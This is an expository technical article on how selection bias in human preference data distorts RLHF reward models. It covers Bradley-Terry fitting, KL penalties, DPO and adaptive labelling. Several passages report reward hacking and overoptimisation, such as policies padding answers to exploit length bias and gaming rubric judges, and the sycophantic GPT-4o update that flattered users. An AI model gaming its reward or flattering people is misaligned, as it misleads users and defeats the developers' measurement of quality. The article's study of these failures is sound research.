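# Selection bias in human preference data and reward-model overoptimisation

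## How comparisons become a reward that a policy is trained on

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a network that gives a numerical score to any response to a prompt. They then adjust the language model, called the policy, so that its responses score higher. The judges read only a small sample of what a policy could write, and the reward model has to score the rest.

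Suppose the judges read only answers of 50 to 200 words, and the longer answer was usually better because it held more information. A reward model fitted to those judgements will probably give longer answers higher scores. Training then makes the policy's answers longer, until it eventually writes 2,000 words in reply to a simple question. The judges never read an answer that long, but the reward model still gives it a score, quite possibly a very high one. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use much the same example to explain how reward models fail outside their training data, and they report seeing optimised policies give very long answers where people would prefer a short one.

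Length was a large part of what early RLHF rewarded. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced most of the gain in reward across three settings to longer responses, and found that a reward based only on length reproduced most of the downstream improvement. They attributed this to reward models learning length biases from preference data. In the training data that *RRM* (2024) analyses, the preferred response was the longer one in about 60% of pairs.

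Newer results complicate the case. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, trained reward models on four sets of pairs that differed in length and tested how well they ranked long responses. Standard reward models, which add a scoring layer to a language model, did about equally well whichever set they were trained on, while models that write out their verdict as text did better after training on longer responses. But AI judges supplied most of the labels, and ranking a few answers tests a reward model less severely than optimising a policy against its score. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), answers on a chat benchmark averaged 668 tokens before training against a reward model, 729 after training on chat prompts, and only 400 after training on mathematical prompts. This kind of training can therefore produce runaway length, but does not always do so.

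RLHF is now one part of post-training, which covers everything after a model has learned to predict text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as a known solution or a suite of software tests, and needs no preference labels. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model judges each criterion separately, and a formula combines the judgements into a score. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4 report using rubric-guided data and a reward model that writes its judgements for tasks that are hard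 to verify, though laboratories only partly document such practices.

Learned preference rewards are still used because they apply almost anywhere, but *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) notes that they need preference labels and are opaque. Rubric-based rewards can also be hacked. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges who applied the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without the rubric preferred the model from before training.

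### Which comparisons exist

The pipeline has six steps: choosing prompts, sampling responses, pairing them, collecting judgements on each pair, fitting the reward model and optimising the policy. The people and procedures involved in the first four steps determine the data the reward model is fitted to, often without anyone deliberately choosing it.

Prompts come from a development team, from hired annotators who invent them while talking to the model, or from the users of a product. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training recipe became standard, Lambert gives 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the later optimisation, and notes that OpenAI did not document whether the two stages shared prompts. If the stages use different prompts, the policy can be trained on kinds of requests for which nobody compared two answers.

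The responses usually come from a recent version of the policy, so its probabilities determine which ones annotators see. Annotators will almost never see a response that the policy produces once in 100,000 samples. Lambert's chapter on preference data describes a widespread assumption that such "on-policy" data, loosely meaning data from the current family of models, works best. Pooling responses from many unrelated models widens the range of text but may leave out responses typical of the model being trained. The labelled responses often come from the reference policy, which is the policy before optimisation.

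Two samples per prompt form only one pair, but eight form 28, so someone has to write a rule for choosing which pairs to compare. UltraFeedback, a public dataset, pairs the highest-rated response with a random lower-rated one, so it never compares two mediocre responses. In mathematics, developers can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the pair automatically, but then no label shows which of two correct solutions is clearer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, treats the selection of pairs as a problem of experimental design, in which an algorithm can choose each comparison based on earlier labels.

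Annotators judge the responses, but the interface limits what they can express. A scale with an even number of points rules out ties, and a thumbs-up button records an opinion of one response rather than a comparison. When annotators judge every turn of a conversation, it normally continues from the answer they chose, so each choice also determines which prompts come later. Commercial arrangements also affect which data is kept. Lambert describes a typical contract with weekly deliveries over six weeks, in which the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. Each remaining preference label records only that an annotator preferred one of two responses to the same prompt, and both responses may be wrong.

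### Fitting the reward model

Liu and colleagues use a pair of answers from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models, as a running example. Asked who the South African president is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking a current source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

To turn such verdicts into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each response $i$ a hidden strength $p_i > 0$ and sets the probability that $i$ beats $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, with $r$ the reward, gives, for responses $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$,

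$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The reward model $r_\theta$ is typically a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that returns a single number. Its parameters $\theta$ are set to minimise the average, over all labelled pairs, of

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_c) - r_\theta(x,y_r)\big),$$

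where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

Suppose an untrained reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.4. The difference of 0.8 implies a 69% chance that an annotator prefers the first, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the chance would be 31% and the loss 1.17. If training moves the scores to 1.7 and −0.1, the chance rises to 86% and the loss falls to 0.15. Adding ten to both scores changes neither the chance nor the loss, so only differences in reward between responses to the same prompt matter.

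If the preferred answer in a pair is correct and much longer than the incorrect one, raising the reward model's weight on either correctness or length lowers the loss, so the pair cannot separate the two. Other pairs might, but only over the range of lengths they cover. For example, a toy reward model might add 2 points for a correct answer and 0.5 points per hundred words. If all the labelled answers are between 50 and 200 words, a difference in length is worth at most 0.75 points, so a correct answer always beats a wrong one. But a wrong answer of 2,000 words scores 10 points, while a correct one of 200 words scores 3. No labelled pair contradicts this scoring rule, because the loss covers only responses that people compared. Real reward models are not linear in word count, and how they behave this far outside the labelled range is an empirical question.

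### Optimising the policy

In the last step the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm raises the probability of those that score well. New comparisons arise only if the developers go back for more labels. To keep the policy from drifting too far, they usually subtract a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

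$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference policy gives each of two answers half the time and the trained policy gives them 90% and 10% of the time, the divergence is 0.37 nats. The KL-penalised objective is then

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\theta(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

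averaged over prompts, where a larger $\beta$ holds the policy closer to its starting point. Its exact solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

That exponential can greatly amplify rare responses. Suppose the reference policy writes a 2,000-word answer once in 10,000 tries and a 200-word answer otherwise, all equally correct. The toy reward model scores the long answer 9 points higher. With $\beta = 1$, the solution multiplies the long answer's odds by about 8,100, so the optimised policy writes it 45% of the time, at a divergence of only 3.4 nats. A labelled dataset of 33,000 prompts, with two responses each sampled from the reference policy, would contain about seven such answers.

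In this case, long answers are a thinly labelled region, meaning a set of prompts and responses with few or no preference labels relative to how often the optimised policy's outputs fall in it. Coverage is how well the labelled examples represent the responses that a given policy produces. Both depend on the policy, so the same 33,000 pairs cover the reference policy well and the optimised one badly.

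Best-of-n reaches a similar end without any training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. The usual figure for its KL divergence is

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

or 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 5.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. The formula follows from ranks. Let $u$ be the fraction of reference responses that score below a given one. For a single draw $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, while the best of $n$ draws has density $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence is the average of $\log(nu^{n-1})$ under that density, where $\log u$ averages $-1/n$.

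The argument ignores repeated responses, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when no single response is likely to come up twice among the $n$ draws. With two equally likely outcomes, the true divergence cannot exceed $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.40 at $n = 10$ and keeps growing with $n$. The same KL divergence also corresponds to different amounts of optimisation under different methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve comparable optimisation.

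### Proxy reward, true reward and the gold model

The reward model's score is the proxy reward, and the quality it is meant to track is the true reward. Overoptimisation is the stage of training at which proxy reward keeps rising while true reward falls. Reward hacking is behaviour that obtains high measured reward without serving the intended goal, whether the measure is a learned model, a rubric or a set of software tests. Gao and colleagues class overoptimisation of reward models as a special case of reward hacking. Reward hacking can also occur without overoptimisation, since a policy may pad some of its answers to score higher while its average true reward is still rising.

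Finding the turning point requires measuring true reward many times, and human labels are too expensive for that. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a large "gold" reward model, InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. They sampled pairs of responses from a policy and marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred, producing 100,000 comparisons. They held back a tenth of these for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score as the divergence grew.

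The gold model stands in for human annotators, but its labels contain no disagreement or inattention. The set-up also leaves out, as its designers acknowledge, any gap between what annotators choose and what they actually want. Gold and proxy models share an architecture, so they may share mistakes, in which case the measured gap between them is too small. The gold model is itself a reward model fitted to a finite set of human comparisons, so its score for a 2,000-word answer is also an extrapolation. A falling gold score is therefore good evidence that the proxy has diverged from the gold model, but weaker evidence that people would like the responses less.

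## When the choice of what to label biases a reward model

Most of the comparisons that a reward model has to predict are never labelled. How much this matters depends on why the labels are missing. Suppose a company has a million pairs of responses and pays to have 30,000 of them labelled. If it chooses the 30,000 at random, they will resemble the rest. If it keeps only the pairs on which its annotators agreed, or relies on users who choose to give feedback, the labelled pairs can differ systematically from the rest, and collecting more labels in the same way will not correct the bias.

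Statisticians call the resulting error sample selection bias, because the labelled examples are not a random sample of those the model will be used on. Economists studied it early because they see wages only for people who have jobs. Suppose that having children makes a woman less likely to take a job but does not affect the wage she could earn. Mothers who work will then tend to be those who had good offers, so children will seem to raise pay among working women. *Sample selection bias as a specification error* (Heckman, 1979) treats this as a case of omitted variables, since a regression on workers alone leaves out a term for how selection into work shifts the unmeasured influences on pay. Heckman proposed a two-stage correction and applied it to a model of women's labour supply. It first estimates each person's chance of being in the sample, then uses that estimate to supply the missing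 term.

His procedure works only for linear regression. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) extended the analysis to classifiers, which predict a category instead of a quantity. A reward model is close to a classifier because it is trained to predict which of two responses a labeler prefers.

### Four cases

A pair $z$ consists of a prompt and two responses to it, $y_1$ and $y_2$. Its verdict $v$ is 1 if an annotator would prefer $y_1$ and 0 if the annotator would prefer $y_2$, so every pair has a verdict even if nobody labels it. The indicator $s$ is 1 if the pair enters the training data with its verdict, and 0 otherwise. The cases differ in how the probability of selection, $P(s=1 \mid z, v)$, depends on $z$ and $v$.

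| Case | Chance of selection | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | The same for every pair and verdict | Annotators judge a random tenth of all logged pairs |
| Selection on inputs | Varies with $z$ but not with $v$, and is never zero | Programming questions get ten times as many labels as poetry |
| Region without labels | Zero for some $z$ that the policy produces | Nobody compares two correct proofs |
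| Selection on the verdict | Varies with $v$ for the same $z$ | A developer deletes pairs on which raters disagree |

Zadrozny classifies selection slightly differently, separating selection that depends on the label alone from selection that depends on both label and input. Her results assume that no region is left unlabelled. She also gives statisticians' terms for missing data. Labels are "missing completely at random" when selection is random, "missing at random" when it depends on inputs, and "not missing at random" when it depends on both input and label. The term "missing at random" is confusing, because the labels are missing at random only among pairs with the same $z$.

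Bayes' rule shows why dependence on the verdict is so important. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds that $y_1$ wins among the *recorded* verdicts on a pair are

$$\log\frac{P(v=1 \mid z, s=1)}{P(v=0 \mid z, s=1)} = \underbrace{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}_{\text{true reward gap}} + \log\frac{P(s=1 \mid z, v=1)}{P(s=1 \mid z, v=0)}.$$

The last term is zero whenever selection does not depend on which answer the annotator preferred, so oversampling programming questions by a factor of ten leaves the recorded preference on each question correct. But if a pair is twice as likely to be kept when the longer answer wins, the longer answer gains $\log 2$, or about 0.7 points of reward. Collecting more labels in the same way does not remove this bias.

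Choosing where prompts come from is usually selection on inputs, and so is choosing which models write the responses. A company that takes prompts from its paying customers gets the subjects those customers ask about. Even a random sample of responses is random only with respect to some policy. If a developer labels a random sample of pairs from the reference policy, and training then changes the policy, the new policy produces different responses. The old sample now over-represents some kinds of response and may lack others altogether. This is covariate shift, a change in which inputs occur while the preference between any given pair stays the same. Optimising a policy causes covariate shift even if nobody made a mistake in collecting the data.

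### Why selection on inputs is sometimes harmless

Zadrozny proved that selection on inputs does not affect logistic regression in large samples, provided every input has some chance of selection. In one simulation, she drew 1,000 points between −10 and 10, gave each a yes-or-no label with a probability that followed a logistic curve, then discarded most of the points on the left. The curve fitted to the remaining points was the same as before. The Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression on a difference of scores, so the result also applies to reward models that meet the same conditions.

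The loss for each pair is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. If some setting of the parameters predicts the true probability for every pair, that setting minimises the total loss however often each pair appears.

"Large samples" here means enough labels in every region, not just a large total. With $n$ labels on pairs whose true preference rate is $p$, the standard error of the estimated reward gap is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. A 60% preference corresponds to a gap of 0.41. With 2,000 labels, the standard error is 0.05, so the estimate is reliable. With 20 labels, the standard error is 0.46, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. Selection on inputs therefore makes the estimates noisy in regions with few labels.

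The proof also assumes that the true probabilities have a form the model can express. If they do not, the model is misspecified, and no setting of its parameters reproduces the true reward everywhere. Suppose people like answers of 300 words best, preferring them to answers of 100 words in 73% of comparisons and to answers of 500 words also in 73%. A reward model that is linear in length has to assign the same value to each additional 200 words. If 90% of the labelled pairs compare 100 words with 300 and the rest compare 300 with 500, the best fit sets that value at 0.78 points, and the model predicts that 68% of people prefer 500 words to 300, when in fact 27% do. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the fitted value of length is zero. If 90% of the pairs compare 300 words with 500, the model gives the shortest answer the highest reward.

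Each of these fits has unlimited data and correct labels for both kinds of pair. A model that could also use the square of the length would recover the preference for 300 words from any mixture of the two. A misspecified model has to accept more error on one kind of pair to reduce error on the other, and the fit weights each kind by its frequency in the data.

Zadrozny's experiment on a public dataset of adults shows how the methods differ. She trained several classifiers on samples in which people under 30 were nine times as likely to appear as older people, then tested them on everyone. For logistic regression, the extra error from using a biased sample shrank as the sample grew. For naive Bayes, which assumes that a person's characteristics are independent of one another within each category, the error rate rose as the biased sample grew. A soft-margin support vector machine, which draws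 a boundary while tolerating some mistakes, improved with more data but never matched one trained on an unbiased sample. Decision trees did better than her analysis predicted, and she had only a tentative explanation.

A reward model with billions of parameters can fit far more complex patterns than a straight line can, so it is unlikely to fail as crudely as the length example. But the assumption that a single reward explains everybody's choices may be wrong too. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) cites a finding that averaging over people with different aims amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often it beats the others. An option's score then depends on which others it was compared with. A mediocre answer compared mostly with bad ones can score higher than a good answer compared mostly with excellent ones, however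 flexible the network is.

### Direct preference optimisation and the frequency of pairs

The clearest recent analysis of this problem concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference labels without a separate reward model. DPO starts from the exact solution of the KL-penalised objective, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving it for the reward gives

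$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the factor that rescales the probabilities to sum to one. It depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are subtracted. Putting the result into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

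which developers can minimise directly by adjusting the policy. Every policy thus has an implicit reward, equal to $\beta$ times the log of how much more likely it makes a response than the reference policy does.

The derivation assumes that the policy can assign any probability to any response. Real language models have far fewer parameters than there are possible responses, so their implicit rewards form a limited set. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) showed that DPO picks the reward in this set that best matches the true preferences, weighting each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data. The weights make no difference if the true reward is in the set, but otherwise they can determine which response the policy favours.

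Gopalan and colleagues give an example with one prompt and three responses, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1. The policy has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1. It starts at $\theta=0$, where each response has probability one third, and raising $\theta$ makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. If most of the labels compare the first response with the third, DPO raises $\theta$ to fit them, because the first is better. This makes the second response less likely, even though it is the best of the three. The paper assumes unlimited data generated exactly by the Bradley-Terry model and a reference policy that gives every response a reasonable chance, so the failure can occur without noisy labels or missing responses.

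The reversal requires a fairly lopsided dataset. In the weighted fit, it begins once the first-against-third pair makes up about 65% of the comparisons, with the rest split equally between the other two pairs. At 90%, with $\beta=1$, the probability of the best response falls from 33% to 16%, that of the second-best rises to 54%, and average true reward drops from 2 to 1.87. With equal numbers of each pair, DPO correctly favours the best response.

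If a developer sampled two responses independently from this reference policy, the three pairs would appear equally often and the problem would not arise. The imbalance in the example must come from a rule for choosing which samples to pair, and such rules are common.

Gopalan and colleagues say that ordinary two-stage RLHF, unlike DPO, would not lower the average reward in their example, but they assume that its reward model is accurate. A separately trained reward model minimises the same frequency-weighted loss, so it would have the same problem if it too could not express the true reward. However, the set of rewards it can express is different and perhaps less restrictive. Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy, AuxDPO, which adds adjustable terms to DPO for the parts of the reward that the policy cannot express. It beat plain DPO on two benchmarks with three language models, which suggests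 that misspecification harms performance in practice. But that comparison does not measure how often unequal pair frequencies reverse a preference in a large model.

### Responses that nobody compared with each other

If a response has no chance of being selected for labelling, more data does not help even a perfectly flexible model learn its value. In preference data, a response with many labels can also lack a known value relative to another.

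Think of the responses to a prompt as points on a graph, with a line between any two that annotators have compared. Suppose a question has two answers in prose, A and B, and two written as bulleted lists, C and D. Annotators prefer A to B in 73% of comparisons and C to D in 73%, but nobody compares prose with a list. Bradley-Terry puts A one point above B and C one point above D. The scores

$$A = 1,\quad B = 0,\quad C = 1 + c,\quad D = c$$

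fit the labels equally well for every value of $c$. At $c=-5$ the worst prose answer beats the best list by four points, and at $c=5$ the worst list beats the best prose answer by the same margin. If the reference policy writes each of the four equally often, then with $\beta=1$ the optimised policy writes a list 0.7% of the time in the first case and 99.3% of the time in the second.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that the rewards for each prompt also contain an arbitrary constant. This constant is harmless because the policy never has to choose between answers to different prompts. The value of $c$, however, matters a great deal, since it affects the choice between prose and lists.

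When the labels do not determine $c$, in a simple case it keeps its starting value. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, one of which records whether an answer is a list. That feature has the same value for both answers in every labelled pair, so it cancels, and the loss does not depend on its weight. Ordinary gradient descent therefore leaves the weight at its initial value. A penalty on large weights would shrink it towards zero, which amounts to guessing that the format makes no difference. In a neural network the features share parameters, so training on same-format pairs will also change $c$, in a direction that depends on the architecture and on what the network learned before.

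Ordinary labelling practices can produce this pattern. Developers often sample both responses in a pair from the current policy and collect labels in batches as the policy changes. If an early version wrote prose and a later one wrote lists, each batch contains only one style, and no label compares the two. Automatic labelling in mathematics leaves a similar gap because it never compares two correct solutions directly. They may still be linked through comparisons with the same wrong answer, but if correct solutions always win, those comparisons cannot show which of the two is better.

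A modest number of bridging labels would be enough to estimate the offset $c$. If annotators compared A with C a hundred times and split evenly, the standard error of $c$ would be 0.2 points, which is small compared with the arbitrary values above.

Taken literally, almost every response in a real dataset has this problem, because most prompts have only a few responses and no text appears under two prompts. A reward model can be useful only if it treats different texts as alike in the respects that matter. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar make this precise using causal inference, the study of how to infer the effects of a treatment. They treat the prompt and pair of responses that a person receives as the treatment. One of their assumptions, positivity, is that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring. This is unrealistic for whole texts, so they replace it with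 a weaker assumption about underlying features such as truthfulness and conciseness. A dataset should then contain every combination of the features that people care about, rather than every text.

They tested what happens when some combinations of features are rare, using UltraFeedback responses rated for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label training sets in which the correlation between the two features ranged from 0 to 0.9. They then tested the reward models on new pairs from the same distribution and on pairs in which the features were negatively correlated.

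| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same distribution | Accuracy, features negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

A developer who looked only at the middle column would see almost nothing wrong. The correlation across UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, so the third row is the realistic one. The correlation explains only part of the gap, since models trained without any correlation still lose almost five points on the negatively correlated pairs. Every combination of features still occurred, so enough data would in principle have repaired the damage. The experiment therefore concerns sparse labels rather than a region with none, and it suggests that problems start in practice well before the chance of selection reaches zero.

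### When the verdict decides whether a label survives

Developers who want cleaner data may ask several people to judge each pair and keep it only if they all agree. This looks like quality control, but it makes selection depend on the verdict. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and a developer keeps the pair only if three independent raters give the same answer. All three choose A with probability $0.6^3 = 0.216$, and all three choose B with probability $0.4^3 = 0.064$. Among the pairs that survive, A wins

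$$\frac{0.216}{0.216+0.064} = 77\%$$

of the time. The reward gap rises from 0.41 to 1.22, exactly three times its true value. The same happens at any preference rate, because cubing both probabilities triples the log-odds.

If the developer applies the filter to every pair, all the rewards triple. The ranking of responses stays the same, so best-of-n picks the same winners. A KL-penalised policy moves further from its starting point than the developer intended, because tripling the reward has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by three. Tripling $\beta$ corrects this. The filter also discards 72% of the judgements on a 60–40 pair but only 27% on a 90–10 pair, so easy choices make up a larger share of the dataset, which matters if the reward model is misspecified.

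A filter does more damage when it applies to only some of the comparisons on a prompt. Suppose response C beats B in 65% of comparisons, which makes C slightly better than A. The labels on A and B come from a supplier that requires three raters to agree, while those on C and B come from one that uses a single rater. The fitted model puts A 1.22 points above B and C only 0.62 above B, so it ranks A over C. If nobody has compared A with C directly, nothing in the data contradicts that ranking. If the filter instead applied to every comparison on some prompts and none on others, it would preserve the ranking within each prompt but push the policy three times as hard on the filtered prompts.

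Discarding ties has a similar effect. If 30% of annotators prefer A, 20% prefer B and 50% see no difference, deleting the ties leaves A with 60% of the verdicts and a reward gap of 0.41. Counting each tie as half a win for both gives A 55% and a gap of 0.20. Either convention can be reasonable if ties are equally common everywhere. But if ties are common among short factual answers and rare among essays, for example, dropping them inflates small differences between factual answers more than between essays.

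A pairing rule can depend on the ratings without biasing the reward model. UltraFeedback's rule pairs the top-rated response with a random lower-rated one, so the ratings determine which pairs exist. Suppose each place in the ranking goes to one of the remaining responses with probability proportional to its strength, as Bradley-Terry suggests. Then, when A and B are paired, the odds that A is the winner are the ratio of their chances of coming top, which is the ratio of their strengths, just as in an ordinary comparison. Pairing the top-rated response with the *bottom*-rated one would distort these odds. With three responses of strength 1.5, 1 and 1, the strongest would win 65% of its recorded comparisons with either of the others, when its true rate is 60%.

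The best measurements of how people's opinions of items affect which ones they rate come from recommender systems, where users choose what to rate. *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes a survey that asked users to rate randomly chosen items and compared the results with ratings of items the users had picked. Users mostly rated what they liked, and were also more likely to rate items they found particularly good or bad.

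In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) showed how badly selective labelling can mislead an evaluation. They filled in a table of film ratings so that they knew every true value, then revealed only 5% of it, making a one-star rating 64 times less likely to appear than a four-star one. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films, and another wrongly gave five stars to the same number of four-star films. The first set had a much larger true average error, 0.102 stars against 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, the first set looked better, with an error of 0.011 against 0.173, because most of its errors were on hidden ratings. Testing a reward model on held-out pairs from a filtered dataset carries the same risk, because the test pairs have passed through the same filter.

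They also used real ratings from a Yahoo music dataset, in which 15,400 users had given over 300,000 ratings to songs they chose themselves, and 5,400 of those users had also rated ten random songs. A standard method trained on the self-chosen ratings had a mean squared error of 1.89 on the random songs. Weighting each rating by the inverse of its estimated chance of appearing in the data cut the error to 0.99. In a smaller dataset, 290 people shopped for a coat online, then rated 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. The same approach reduced the error there from 1.20 to 1.09.

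For the songs, Schnabel and colleagues set aside 5% of the random ratings to estimate how the chance of a rating appearing depended on its value. They could not have estimated this from the self-chosen ratings alone, which omit the opinions people didn't share. Similarly, a developer who deletes split votes and ties from preference data without recording them loses the evidence needed to estimate which pairs were likely to be kept.

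These results apply only loosely to most preference datasets, where hired annotators judge the pairs they receive, but much more closely to feedback that users volunteer.

### Rater bias, noise and confounding

Several other faults in preference data can look like selection bias. One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the same population of annotators judged every pair and the developer kept every verdict. This would remove selection bias but not rater bias, because annotators who are too impressed by confident answers would be just as impressed by those in the previously unlabelled pairs.

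Label noise would also remain. If annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time but one click in ten is a mistake, the recorded rate is 82%, and the reward gap shrinks from 2.2 to 1.5. Collecting more labels of the same kind would only make the estimate of this smaller gap more precise. This kind of noise shrinks reward gaps, while an agreement filter widens them, and either can distort a ranking if it affects some responses more than others.

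Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's second important assumption, unconfoundedness, requires that the prompts and responses a person receives carry no information about that person's tastes. This assumption is easily violated when people write their own prompts. In one of their examples, medical experts ask specialised questions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. Laypeople would have liked those answers less, but they didn't ask those questions. A reward model trained on the experts' judgements may learn to reward jargon. The judgements are correct for the experts, so the harm depends on who asks such questions later. If only experts do, their preferences are the right ones to learn.

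Recording each judge's aims allows a weaker assumption, called overlap, that people with each aim have some chance of judging every kind of pair. The public dataset HH-RLHF does not meet even this assumption, because annotators judged helpfulness on ordinary requests in one part and harmlessness on prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour in the other. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used an extended version with synthetic labels for both criteria on every pair. They varied how often the criterion matched the type of prompt and told the reward models which criterion applied. When the two always matched, as in the original dataset, accuracy on mismatched pairs was just under 55% for all three designs they tried. Accuracy rose as they mixed in more mismatched pairs. Giving each criterion its own output and training the network to discard information about the type of prompt both helped, but neither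 made up for a complete lack of overlap.

A well-known failure shows how hard these faults are to separate from outside. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed in combination with the others. In a passage that Willison (2025) highlights, the company says it believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal. A shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

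Clicks like these could well suffer from selection on the verdict. For example, a plain answer and a flattering one might each please 70% of readers. If 1% of the pleased readers click thumbs-up on the plain answer and 3% of the displeased click thumbs-down, 44% of its clicks are positive. If flattery makes pleased readers twice as likely to click, the share rises to 61% for the flattering answer. A reward based on the share of positive clicks would then favour the flattering answer, even though both answers please the same number of readers.

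OpenAI's explanation shows that volunteered feedback entered the reward and that the company thinks it may have contributed, but it does not establish that selection bias was the cause. The users who clicked may have had the same tastes as everyone else, and most people may enjoy flattery in the moment, which would be rater bias. Or the clicks may have been reasonable evidence that received too much weight against the main reward. Asking a random sample of users to judge responses would help to distinguish selection bias from rater bias. If those users liked flattery as much as the ones who clicked, selection was not the cause.

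## What changes when earlier labels decide what is labelled next

Developers usually collect preference labels in batches. They label one batch, fit a reward model, train the policy and then choose the next batch, so earlier labels affect which comparisons are labelled later. In the three common forms of this adaptive collection, developers label responses that the current policy produces, responses that the reward model is unsure about, or responses that the reward model scores highly. The first form also partly selects for high scores, because training has already made high-scoring responses more common.

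### Why the selection rule drops out of the likelihood

An agreement filter distorts rewards because a pair's own verdict affects whether the pair survives. An adaptive rule uses only the verdicts on earlier pairs. Write $H_{t-1}$ for everything recorded before step $t$, and $\theta$ for the unknown parameters of the true reward. The probability of the whole record is

$$\prod_t P(z_t \mid H_{t-1})\; P(v_t \mid z_t, \theta).$$

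The first factor, the selection rule, may depend in a complicated way on earlier verdicts and on reward models fitted to them, but it does not contain $\theta$. Changing $\theta$ changes only the second factor, so the value of $\theta$ that makes the record most probable is the same whether or not the analyst knows the rule. A developer can therefore fit the usual Bradley-Terry loss to adaptively collected labels without modelling how the pairs were chosen.

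Rubin (1976) showed in *Inference and Missing Data* that likelihood and Bayesian methods can ignore the selection process if the data are missing at random and the parameters governing selection are distinct from those of interest. Statisticians call this ignorability. When data are missing at random, selection may depend on labels already recorded as well as on inputs, but not on the missing labels.

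Statisticians have used "missing at random" inconsistently. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes two versions. The weaker concerns only the pattern of missing data that occurred, and the stronger covers every pattern that could have occurred. Software that chooses pairs using only recorded data satisfies the stronger version, because it would have done so whatever the labels had been. A labelling tool that lets annotators skip pairs may satisfy neither, because skipping can depend on a verdict that nobody records.

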